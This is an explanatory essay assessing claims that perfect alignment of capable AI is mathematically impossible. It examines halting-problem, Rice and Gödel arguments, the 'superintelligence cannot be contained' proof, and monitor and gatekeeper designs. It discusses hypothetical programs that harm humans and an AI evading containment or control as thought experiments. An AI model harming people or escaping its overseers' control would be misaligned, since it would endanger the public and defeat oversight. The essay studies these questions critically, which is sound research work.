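# Is perfect alignment of a highly capable AI system mathematically impossible?

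## What would it mean to prove perfect alignment impossible?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what people want. In its April 2026 announcement *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, King's College London said that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, citing a paper in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. The claim is unclear because it could be about the systems themselves, the methods engineers have for building them, what anyone can check about them, or whether "what people want" means anything definite. The announcement switches between two of these meanings. Its opening line calls perfect alignment impossible, while a later line calls "perfect guaranteed alignment" impossible. These claims differ because a system could behave perfectly without anyone being able to guarantee that it will.

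### Alignment, perfection and capability

In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, the preprint of the *PNAS Nexus* paper, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) describe alignment as the challenge of designing AI systems that act consistently with human values and intentions. Values and intentions are different things, and Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses a longer list from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: an AI system might answer to people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. The choice matters for any impossibility proof. A ten-line program can follow the instruction "add these two whole numbers" without exception, but people still argue about what it would mean to follow human values without exception.

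The *intended objective* is what the people concerned want from the system, and the *specified objective* is what they wrote down, rewarded or trained for. A hospital might instruct a scheduling program to minimise the average length of the waiting list, and the program might do so by striking patients off it. The program would then meet its specified objective but fail the intended one. Großmann traces the worry about this mismatch to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the purpose they really desire. If "aligned" meant only "meets the specified objective", the hospital's program would count as aligned, and many of the difficulties in the literature would disappear by definition.

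*Perfect alignment* means that a system's behaviour satisfies the intended objective in every situation the system can encounter. Whether it is impossible can depend on both the requirement of no exceptions and the range of situations. A system that goes wrong once in ten billion decisions is not perfectly aligned. Most of the theorems cover every conceivable input of any length, which is a wider range than the situations a system can encounter. A machine that runs for thirty years, for example, encounters only a finite number of situations.

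The term "sufficiently capable" also needs defining. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence as a system that surpasses human intelligence in all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Quanta Magazine quotes, is slightly weaker, requiring a superintelligence to greatly outperform people in *virtually* all domains of interest. The proofs make little use of either definition and rely instead on Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given unlimited memory and time. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues hold that any AGI must be Turing-complete, and Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds open-ended self-modification.

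Turing-completeness is an odd stand-in for capability. An ordinary programming-language interpreter with unlimited memory is Turing-complete, though it has no plans and no knowledge of the world. A correct interpreter also does exactly what its makers intended, which is to run whatever program it receives. So a theorem that no Turing-complete system could be perfectly aligned with any objective at all would be false. Moreover, no physical computer, however capable, is strictly Turing-complete, because its memory is finite.

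### Five claims under one headline

Even with these terms fixed, "perfect alignment is impossible" can stand for at least five claims.

| Claim | Content | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | No sufficiently capable system is perfectly aligned. | One capable, perfectly aligned system, even if nobody recognises it |
| Construction claim | No method reliably produces a perfectly aligned capable system. | A method that does |
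| Decision claim | No single algorithm sorts every possible system correctly into aligned and misaligned. | An algorithm that always answers and never errs, on any system |
| Certification claim | Nobody can establish of the particular system in front of them that it is aligned. | A proof about that system |
| Target claim | There is no coherent objective for the system to be aligned with. | A coherent objective that captures what the people concerned want |

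The existence claim, that no highly capable system is perfectly aligned, is the strongest of the claims about systems. If it is true, then no method can produce a perfectly aligned system and nobody can truthfully certify one. Neither of these consequences implies the existence claim. A perfectly aligned system might exist even if engineers have no method for finding it, or they might build one by luck and have no way of knowing that it is aligned.

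The target claim differs in that it concerns people rather than the machine. Vinding (2018) gave an early version in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, arguing that human values are non-unique and that people disagree about them more than they tend to notice, so the problem is less well-defined than many suppose. He added that even a single person's preferences could not be put into a machine with any precision. That second argument is a construction claim, because it accepts that a target exists but denies that anyone can build a system that meets it. Großmann separates the two claims more carefully. He argues first that alignment has no unique, static target, and then that even with a fixed target, reliably constructing or certifying a system that satisfies it is generally infeasible across open-ended conditions. He also grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted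 conditions, so his "not solvable" is much weaker than the existence claim.

A verifier is an algorithm that reads a system and either passes or rejects it. It is *sound* if it never passes a misaligned system and *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. The decision claim is that no verifier can be both sound and complete and always reach a verdict.

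Popular accounts tend to start from this claim and finish with the existence claim. OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment*, an opinion piece, begins from arguments that a *universal safety checker* is provably impossible, and two paragraphs later has the same mathematics turning into "a proof that alignment is impossible". A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *8 квадрильйонів років на перевірку* ("8 quadrillion years to check"), has a headline announcing that scientists have proved safe AI impossible. The text beneath it cites a 1953 theorem about programs that check arbitrary code. (The 8 quadrillion years are the time a very fast computer would need to try every courier route through thirty cities, which has no particular connection with AI.)

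### The halting problem

The decision claim rests on a theorem about Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The tape never runs out and there is no time limit. Turing machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so results about them hold for programs in general.

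The halting problem is the task of finding one algorithm that takes any program and any input and correctly reports, after a finite time, whether the program stops on that input or runs for ever. A proof by contradiction shows that no such algorithm exists. The result goes back to Alan Turing's paper of 1936–37, although the name dates from the 1950s.

1. Suppose that the algorithm exists, and call it H. Given a program p and an input x, H always stops, and answers "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if it does not.
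2. Use H to build a program G. Given the text of a program p, G first runs H on p with p's own text as the input. If H answers "yes", G goes into an endless loop. If H answers "no", G stops.
3. Run G on its own text. If H answers "yes, G stops", then G loops for ever. If H answers "no, G never stops", then G stops. H is wrong in both cases, so H does not exist.

A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if, like this one, no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. People often read too much into the proof. It shows that every checker gets some program wrong, but there is no program that every checker gets wrong. Software tools have proved, for instance, that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. If a program stops, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting, but there is no general method for confirming that a program never stops.

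### A safe, a sorting program and Goldbach's conjecture

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to AI with a deliberately small set-up. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code which of them may run. A program must never open the safe, which it can do only by executing the instruction OPEN.

A program that sorts a list of names and stops, with no OPEN in its code, never opens the safe. It is perfectly aligned with the rule, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code. But no algorithm can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. For any machine M and input w, we can write the program "run M on w, and when it stops, open the safe", which is safe exactly when M never stops on w. An algorithm that classified all programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.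 So the decision claim is true here, but the existence claim is false.

The name-sorter example shows that the existence claim about advanced AI doesn't follow from undecidability. It doesn't refute the claim, because a name-sorter is not a highly capable system and people want more from an AI system than for it to leave a safe shut. But the argument doesn't depend on the name-sorter's limited ability, since it also holds for a superhuman chess engine with no OPEN in its code.

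For some other objectives, no perfectly aligned system can exist. If the people concerned want a program that correctly determines whether any given program stops, the halting theorem rules out a perfectly aligned system. Whether one can exist therefore depends on the objective, and a proof that never mentions the objective can hardly settle the question.

Another example from Pérez-Acle separates the decision claim from the certification claim. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true. Nobody can certify this program at present. The decision problem is still trivial, because either an algorithm that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is right about this program,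 even though mathematicians don't know which. Only infinite families of questions can be undecidable. Not knowing whether a single system is safe is a different problem, and a proof could resolve it.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the halting result to nearly all properties of what programs do. Each program computes a function, which may give no answer on some inputs because the program never stops. Let P be any set of these functions except the empty set and the set of all of them. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes is in P. Gumbau Mezquita uses "alignment property" to mean such a set.

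The theorem applies only to properties that are both semantic and non-trivial. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what the program computes, not on how its code is written or how the computation runs. "Has at most 100 internal states" is not semantic, and one can decide it by counting the states. "Stops within five steps" is not semantic either, and one can decide it by running the program for five steps. A property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

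The proof reuses the trick with the safe. We can assume that the function that never gives an answer lies outside P, since otherwise we can swap P with its complement. Let A be a program whose function lies in P. For any machine M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like A. If M stops on w, the new program computes the same function as A, so it has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never answers, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decides whether a program has property P would therefore solve the halting problem.

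Suppose the property "capable and perfectly aligned" is semantic. Rice's theorem applies to it only if it is non-trivial, which requires that some program has it. If no program has it, a verifier that always answers "no" is correct. A proof that uses Rice's theorem to show this property undecidable therefore presupposes that a capable, perfectly aligned program exists, so it cannot also show that none does.

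The theorem also does not cover single systems. Gumbau Mezquita derives the corollary that no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full range of inputs, which reads like a certification claim. But elsewhere in the paper he accepts that an algorithm can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, and his argument depends on what happens after the system modifies itself.

### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

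Many of the papers also appeal to Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about proofs. Let F be a formal system, that is, a language with axioms and rules of proof. Suppose F is consistent, meaning it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Suppose also that an algorithm can list F's axioms and check its proofs, and that F contains a modest amount of whole-number arithmetic. Then F's language contains a sentence that F neither proves nor refutes.

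Let F be a system of this kind that proves only true statements about programs. If F could prove every true statement of the form "p never stops", we could solve the halting problem by running p while searching F's proofs for one that p never stops, because either p would stop or the search would find a proof. No procedure can solve the halting problem, so there is a program that never stops even though F cannot prove it. Suppose we add the instruction "then open the safe" to the end of that program. The new program is safe because it never reaches that instruction, but F cannot prove that it is safe.

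This bears only partly on the certification claim. Which program can't be proved safe depends on F, and a stronger formal system may well prove that program safe. The argument also doesn't show that it is the program an AI company has built. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a verifier tied to one framework must either miss some safe systems or issue some false certificates, which is fair if read as a statement about all systems taken together. In an aside, he mistakenly writes that first-order logic is too weak to contain Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic is ordinarily a first-order theory, and Gödel's theorem applies to it in that form.

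### From one preprint to a crowd of proofs

The current arguments effectively begin with a 2016 preprint by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues on containing a superintelligence, which applies the halting problem to the question of whether a program will harm people. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than forty theorems and conjectures in *Impossibility Results in AI* and sorted them by the mechanism that produces the impossibility.

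They name five mechanisms. Deduction covers the results above, in which finite means must settle infinitely many cases, often involving a program or sentence that refers to itself. Indistinguishability arises when different inner workings produce the same data, so collecting more data cannot distinguish them. Their example is inferring a person's preferences from behaviour without knowing how the person plans. Induction is a problem because finite experience fits many models. Here they cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Trade-offs occur when several desirable properties cannot all hold at once, as in Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting. Intractability occurs when an answer exists but finding it would take more time or memory than anyone has.

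The survey is useful partly because Brcic and Yampolskiy mark which entries have a proof. Rice's theorem and Arrow's theorem are marked as proven, unlike Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The "uncontrollability of AI" is marked as proven "under degenerate conditions". They point out that its proof covers only explicit control, in which the agent takes every command literally, and that the same proof would make humans uncontrollable too, even by themselves. They also define alignment in an unusual way, as a property of a group whose members each do at least as well by working together as they would if some of them acted selfishly. A machine could be aligned with people in that sense without obeying them. They conclude that the deductive results "deny 100%-guarantees for security", which limits what anyone can guarantee but doesn't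 settle whether a perfectly aligned system could exist.

Most of the proofs that followed are also about checking. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They see this as a reason for engineers to build alignment into the architecture from the start. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) presents Gödel-style theorems showing that every checker misses some truth, but notes that AI systems may still prove things no human has proved. Pérez-Acle says his theorems do not establish that deployed agents fail, that harm has any particular probability, or that gatekeeping is hopeless.

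*The Alignment Trap* (2025) sets out five "pillars of impossibility", arguing that an aligned system is too hard to find, check, learn or store, and that training makes matters worse. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) model an AI system that advises a defender in public while an attacker listens in, and prove that giving advice that helps the defender involves a fundamental trade-off. Such advice can fall short of an ideal no matter how well anyone checks it.

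The boldest wording still comes from the paper that made the news, in which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that full alignment between AI and humans is "a mathematical impossibility from Turing-complete systems". That is an existence claim, but the detailed proof in their *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* is of a decision claim, that no algorithm can determine, for every such agent, whether its outputs will eventually settle down.

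## Does the halting problem show that aligned AI cannot exist?

The 2016 preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, uses the halting problem to argue that a superintelligent AI would be uncontrollable. The argument drew wide press attention in 2021, when the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a revised version of the paper under the same title.

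Alfonseca and colleagues start from what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how the people who build a superintelligence can make sure that it acts in their interests. The proposals Bostrom lists either limit what the machine can do, such as by cutting it off from the outside world, or shape its goals in advance. Alfonseca and colleagues assume the best case, in which people have the machine safely locked up for testing and have a perfectly reliable set of control strategies written in a precise programming language. They then ask whether an algorithm could work out if the machine is harmless.

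### The proof

In the paper's model, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. Two other programs are meant to stop it from harming humans. Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) runs Harm and lets R run on D if and only if the result is "false". Control depends on Harm, so the proof only has to show that Harm is impossible.

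Pérez-Acle took his example of the safe from a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, whose input is a machine T and an input I for that machine. HaltHarm first runs T on I without any contact with the outside world, so this run can't hurt anyone. If the run stops, HaltHarm executes HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I, so an algorithm for Harm would solve the halting problem. The proof is correct, and it establishes the decision claim for harm.

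Control, as the theorem defines it, must block every harmful run and let every harmless one go ahead. The theorem shows that no controller can do both, but a controller can still block every harmful run, for example by blocking everything. Alfonseca and colleagues mention total isolation of this kind and object that it would forgo the machine's benefits. The word "contained" in their title suggests a broader result, as does the Max Planck Society's headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The text beneath that headline describes one particular design, an algorithm that first simulates the AI and halts it if the simulation turns out harmful.

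### From every program to a superintelligence

To apply a theorem about all programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from a description of it. They also assume that the state of the world includes every input that such a machine could run, and that the machine's programming language contains the HarmHumans operation. They conclude that a superintelligence in effect includes all Turing machines, and that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem for it.

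This step is weaker than the proof before it. The argument needs a machine that behaves like HaltHarm, doing harm when the program it runs stops, but the assumption only describes a machine that could. For example, a program could take T and I, run T on I, print the result and do nothing else. It would satisfy the whole assumption, since it can run any program and its language contains HarmHumans, which it never uses. Yet it would harm nobody on any input, so a checker that always answers "harmless" would be right about it.

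A machine that does behave like HaltHarm is easy to show to be misaligned, because it harms people when given a program that halts immediately. No algorithm can decide for every input whether the machine will do harm, but an engineer who wanted a safe system would reject it without needing that information.

The 2021 version is more careful than the preprint. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2016 that containment is impossible in principle, but the 2021 abstract changes this to "total containment". The later version also explains that the result means no *single* algorithm can solve every instance of the problem. People already accept approximate solutions to other incomputable problems, such as checking source code. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, in the best case, this leaves an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

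Even that modest statement needs qualifying, because a checker that may answer "don't know" never has to make an error. For a checker that must always answer, the error rate has to mean the share of programs it misjudges, rather than a small chance of error on each program. Pérez-Acle points out that if a checker used coin flips and was right about every program at least two times in three, it could be turned into an ordinary algorithm that is always right, which is impossible. Even if the share of misjudged programs is small, it might include the one that somebody is about to run.

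Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to illustrate how hard the problem is in practice. Among Turing machines with a given number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most symbols on the tape. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers of every size. At the time, mathematicians had settled the question only for machines with fewer than five states, and about forty five-state machines remained. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that if nobody could analyse machines that small, a superintelligence would be even harder to analyse. In 2024, however, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the remaining five-state machines never stop, which confirmed that the leading candidate was a busy beaver. The general problem remains undecidable, but people solved this instance by studying the specific machines involved.

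### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge based its reply on this distinction. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but denies that it makes safe AI impossible. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, no procedure can predict what every program will do, but a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers reason about particular programs every day, and they can write code that makes this easier.

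A program for adding two numbers shows the same thing. For any machine T, consider a program that takes whole numbers a and b and runs T for a steps. It returns a + b − 1 if T has stopped by then, and a + b otherwise. This program adds correctly for all inputs exactly when T never stops. Each run is short, and anyone can check a single sum. But since T could be any machine, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it adds correctly.

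No algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it adds correctly. Calculator makers can still write a one-line program that returns a + b and know why it works. They would run into this limit only if they insisted on accepting any program from anyone and sorting the correct ones from the incorrect ones without error.

CSER holds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and Pérez-Acle offers some evidence for this. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, each between 4 and 24 instructions long, and tested them by running each for a limited number of steps. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps wrongly passed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, but a test of 128 steps missed none at any length. He calls the obstruction "adversarial, not typical". However, random strings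 of instructions are a poor model of an AI system. His program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is also short and readable, yet no one can predict its outcome.

CSER's reply has two weak points. The first is that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line as they would a calculator, and the resulting program consists largely of numbers that nobody chose individually. It is still a specific program rather than an arbitrary one, but it doesn't come with an explanation of why it works. CSER concedes that programs can be complex and have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk. This is a reason to doubt whether anyone can build or certify an aligned system, but it leaves open whether one could exist.

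The second weak point is that HaltHarm, the program in the proof, is itself a particular program that receives arbitrary code as input. Studying one fixed system therefore isn't enough if that system will run whatever code it receives. CSER answers this too, arguing that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. A capable system would choose routines that are likely to finish and help with the task. Humans can also follow any program with pencil and paper, and nobody concludes from this that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

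### Running other people's code

But a general-purpose assistant can't choose all its own code. To do ordinary work on a computer, it has to run software libraries, scripts that users give it and programs it finds online. Many everyday instructions have the same structure as HaltHarm. One example is "Run the tests, and when they finish, put the new version live." If the new version would harm somebody, whether the assistant does harm depends on whether the tests finish. A system that refused all such work would be easier to predict but much less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly argue that problems such as epidemics and climate change are too open-ended for the restricted programs that engineers can formally verify.

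One remedy is to cap the running time. Suppose the assistant runs any outside program for at most a million steps, then abandons it and takes no further action. HaltHarm becomes "run T on I for a million steps, and do harm if it has stopped by then". Anyone can check whether this harms people by running T on I for a million steps. The answer no longer reveals whether T would *ever* stop, so the proof fails at its last step. Melo and colleagues propose a similar design rule, that an AI model must always reach an end state in finitely many steps.

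The cap must be fixed and apply to the total across all runs. If the assistant can save an unfinished program and resume it the next day, enough capped runs add up to an uncapped one. A cap that grows with the size of the input also fails, as the addition program shows. If its wrong sum is replaced with a harmful act, every run is still short, but no algorithm can decide for every T whether the program is harmless on all inputs.

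Pérez-Acle proves that even with a fixed cap of N steps, a checker that is always right about what a program does within the cap must itself take roughly N steps on some programs. If a checker always answered much sooner, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, executes the forbidden instruction if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". The program would have time to act before reaching the cap, so either verdict would be wrong. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with caps from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full number of steps was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that simulated half the permitted steps. In the worst case, then, checking a program beforehand is no quicker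 than running it in a sealed environment and blocking the forbidden instruction if it comes up.

The other remedy is to let the outside program run without a time limit but have a monitor block the HarmHumans instruction. If T halts, HaltHarm reaches its second line and the monitor stops it there. Nobody has to predict whether T halts, and the monitor never interrupts a harmless computation. This prevents the harm, which is the purpose of containment, but it doesn't solve the containment problem as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, because Control must decide before the program starts. Großmann cites the theorem as a limit on monitoring, arguing that no algorithm can decide at runtime whether an action will be harmful. The proof doesn't really support this, because its harmful act is a labelled instruction, which is about the easiest thing for a monitor to recognise.

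An AI system would hurt people through acts like sending a message, moving money or installing software, which are usually harmless, so a monitor can't identify harm from the type of act alone. This means the reduction can apply again. Suppose the assistant is about to install a program at a power station, and the program will cut off the electricity once T has stopped. Whether the installation is harmful depends on whether T ever stops, and the monitor has to decide now whether to allow it. No monitor can be right about every installation of this kind. It can still block all the harmful ones by rejecting programs that nobody understands, but it will also reject some harmless ones.

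Systems that run code from strangers already work like this. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which loads small programs into the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe. Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can run programs, limits the computation in each transaction.

A gatekeeper that never passes an unsafe program will always fail to certify at least one harmless program. Pérez-Acle shows this with a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under the gatekeeper's rules and opens the safe if it finds one. Certifying this program would make it unsafe, so the gatekeeper can't certify it. The search therefore runs forever and the safe stays shut, which makes the program harmless but uncertified. Its code is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's. Whether this matters depends on what people need. In Pérez-Acle's analysis,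 a gatekeeper does its job if it admits every program it must admit and refuses every program it must refuse, and it can either admit or refuse the rest.

So the rejoinder does rule out perfect alignment with one kind of objective. If people want an assistant that installs every harmless program on request and never a harmful one, with no limit on what the programs may be, no assistant can satisfy them. But people who ask for help with their software don't usually expect the assistant to judge every possible program correctly, and one that says "I can't tell what this does, so I won't install it" may be doing what they intended.

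### What undecidability presupposes

Some writers wrongly infer impossibility from undecidability. *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), a blog post, uses a construction like HaltHarm, with a violent sentence in place of the harmful act, to show that no "oracle" could tell whether any given language model will ever produce a sentence advocating violence. It then concludes that preventing language models from advocating violence is impossible. But a language model behind a filter that lets through only chess moves will never advocate violence.

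In fact, undecidability counts against the existence claim. Suppose that no capable system were perfectly aligned. The question "is this capable system perfectly aligned?" would then have the same answer every time, and a program that always printed "no" would decide it. If the question is undecidable among capable systems, at least one of them must be aligned. There must even be infinitely many, because a checker could simply store a finite list and look systems up in it. (This is less impressive than it sounds, since adding a useless line to an aligned program produces another aligned program.)

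The reverse also holds, under a mild condition. Suppose a capable, perfectly aligned program A exists. For any machine T and input I, we can build a program that does everything A does while also running T on I in the background, and that commits one harmful act if T stops. As long as this addition doesn't make the program less capable, every such program is capable, and it is aligned exactly when T never stops on I. An algorithm that could pick out the aligned systems among the capable ones would therefore solve the halting problem. So under this condition, alignment is undecidable among capable systems exactly when at least one of them is perfectly aligned.

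This doesn't prove that a capable, aligned system exists, because the published theorems aren't about capable systems alone. Gumbau Mezquita's claim that any non-trivial alignment property of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable relies on Rice's theorem, which covers all programs. A property is non-trivial in this sense if some programs have it and others don't, and the ones that have it may all be useless. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, HaltHarm is harmless only when it waits for ever for T to finish. Pérez-Acle uses a "silent plan", a program that runs for ever and never does anything visible, which counts as perfectly safe under a rule that only forbids things. The silent plan breaks a rule that requires an answer to every request, but a program that always returns the same number may satisfy it, since the rule he studies doesn't assess the quality of answers. Undecidability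 over all programs therefore leaves open whether capable, aligned systems exist or the only aligned programs are idle or trivial.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) raises a different objection to the use of Rice's theorem. He argues that the traits people want from AI aren't semantic, because they also depend on how fast a program computes. He imagines a self-driving bus full of schoolchildren that has less than a second to choose between three bad outcomes. A program that takes an hour to decide isn't a moral driver, even if it reaches the same decision as a faster one. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem can't show that such traits are undecidable, and that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to use it to argue that nobody could decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent.

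This objection doesn't apply to the HaltHarm proof, which doesn't use Rice's theorem. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if containment means only that a machine never produces harmful output. Requiring a program to answer by a deadline doesn't make the problem decidable either, provided that longer questions allow more time. The program can meet every deadline and still use the extra time to run T a little further, then misbehave once T has stopped, as the addition program does.

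Fox is also unusually open about the assumption behind the whole discussion, which is that at least one machine could be intelligent and have the traits people want. He has to assume this to say anything interesting about such machines. He writes that he knows of no formal justification for it and that he assumes it partly in a spirit of optimism.

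## Does general intelligence make behaviour unpredictable and therefore misaligned?

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue that a system with general intelligence must be unpredictable, and that nobody can perfectly align an unpredictable system. Their paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, is the one behind the 2026 headlines, and its argument doesn't start from harmful programs. They write in their significance statement that the research "proves" perfect alignment to be mathematically unattainable. As a remedy, they propose letting many different AI systems keep one another in check.

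### The argument and its proof

The journal paper only sketches the argument, but its supplement and the 2025 preprint fill in most of the steps:

1. A system with general intelligence must be Turing-complete.
2. Such a system works within a formal framework, and by Gödel's theorem some truths have no proof in that framework. The system will meet some of these truths as it explores its problems.
3. Since it can't settle them by proof, it falls back on heuristics (rules of thumb) or outside data, and this may make its behaviour unpredictable.
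4. Its behaviour is therefore "irreducible", meaning that people can't reduce it to principles they understand and use to control it.
5. Any constraint that people add creates a larger framework with unprovable truths of its own. So no finite stack of controls can guarantee full predictability or alignment.

The supplement's one detailed proof concerns a narrower question, whether an algorithm can tell if any given agent converges. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues model an agent as a process that gives an output for each input and keeps updating itself. The agent *converges* if its output for every input eventually stops changing. For any Turing machine M and input x, they describe an agent that runs M on x in the background. If M stops, the agent's outputs settle on a constant value, and if M never stops, they keep changing. An algorithm that could tell whether any given agent converges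 would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

This reduction works, but it does not imply the paper's further conclusions that convergence is undecidable for "any LLM AI agent" (an LLM is a large language model) and that steering an AI system is "equally impossible".

### Settling down is not alignment

Convergence is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. An agent can converge on insulting everyone who talks to it, and one that reports today's weather should never converge, because the right answer keeps changing.

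We can even build the agents in the proof so that they are all equally aligned. Imagine an assistant that answers every question well and signs each answer either "Regards" or "Best wishes". With each answer, it also runs M for one more step. It alternates between the two phrases until M stops, then always writes "Regards". No algorithm can decide for every M whether the assistant will eventually stop alternating, but its choice of phrase makes no difference to how aligned it is.

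The assistant's maker can ensure that it converges, whatever M does, by adding a line that makes it always write "Regards" after the tenth answer. Giving a program a property can be much easier than finding out whether the program already has it.

The phrase "any LLM AI agent" is also too broad. A language model with frozen parameters, no randomness and no memory of earlier conversations always gives the same answer to the same question, so it converges trivially. The theorem is about self-updating agents as a class, and an engineer may still be able to determine whether a particular one converges.

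### Truths that nobody can prove

The claim that general intelligence requires Turing-completeness is fairly plausible. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. Following a program with pencil and paper is one such competency, so a generally intelligent system could presumably run any program if it had unlimited memory.

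However, an ordinary programming-language interpreter can do this too, and so can much simpler systems that it would be odd to call misaligned. A comment under the blog post *a case for the least forgiving take on alignment* gives the example of Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues contrast Turing-complete systems with systems limited to Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication. An algorithm can determine whether any statement in Presburger arithmetic is true, so they regard these systems as predictable but too weak for general intelligence. Their argument confuses what a system can reason about with what it can do. For example, a program that proves theorems about multiplication but can only print them on a screen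 can behave unexpectedly only in very limited ways.

It is also unclear what "formal framework" a language model works within, since it computes its answers from numerical parameters rather than deriving them from axioms. A formal system can describe that computation, but then Gödel's theorem is less of an obstacle than it seems. Even a system with modest arithmetic can prove every true statement of the form "after n steps, this program has printed y", because the proof can list the n steps. The unprovable truths about a program concern its behaviour over unlimited time, for example that it never stops.

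The paper doesn't show that an AI system would have to settle such a truth before acting. A hospital's scheduling system uses evidence, not mathematical proof, to check whether a bed is free and estimate how long an operation will take, as a human scheduler does. If acting without proof were enough to make a system uncontrollable, the argument wouldn't need Gödel's theorems, because almost every decision is made without proof.

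Some tasks raise undecidable questions, such as whether a stranger's program will ever stop. A system can then decline to answer, like the assistant that won't install software it can't assess, or follow a fixed rule. A self-driving car can't decline to decide in the middle of traffic, but it can follow a rule such as "if in doubt, brake". That rule is also a heuristic, and it makes the car easier to predict. The preprint at first says only that relying on heuristics "may lead to unpredictable outcomes", but its conclusion omits the "may".

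### Irreducible behaviour and known goals

The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term *computational irreducibility* in the 1980s. In its usual sense, it means that a process has no shortcut, so finding its state after a million steps takes roughly a million steps of work. The orbit of a lone planet around a star is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position on any date.

The preprint defines irreducible behaviour differently, as behaviour that people can't reduce to understandable principles "to be controlled". This definition already includes uncontrollability, so irreducibility can't serve as evidence that AI is uncontrollable. The journal paper claims that powerful AI models behave irreducibly, citing a 2012 article that Hector Zenil, the journal paper's senior author, wrote with two colleagues. Neither the paper nor its supplement derives the claim for AI systems.

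Turing-complete systems can run computations that are irreducible in the usual sense. Similarly, Pérez-Acle's result about capped programs shows that, in the worst case, checking what a program does takes about as long as running it. But a Turing-complete system can also run a program that prints "1" forever, and we can predict that program's millionth output without running it.

Some facts about a system's behaviour can be obvious even when the details are irreducible. If any program that prints whole numbers is changed to double each one first, every number it prints will be even, although there may be no quick way to find the millionth. Another comment under *a case for the least forgiving take on alignment* suggests that people come to understand complicated systems in general by looking for parts they can reduce in this way.

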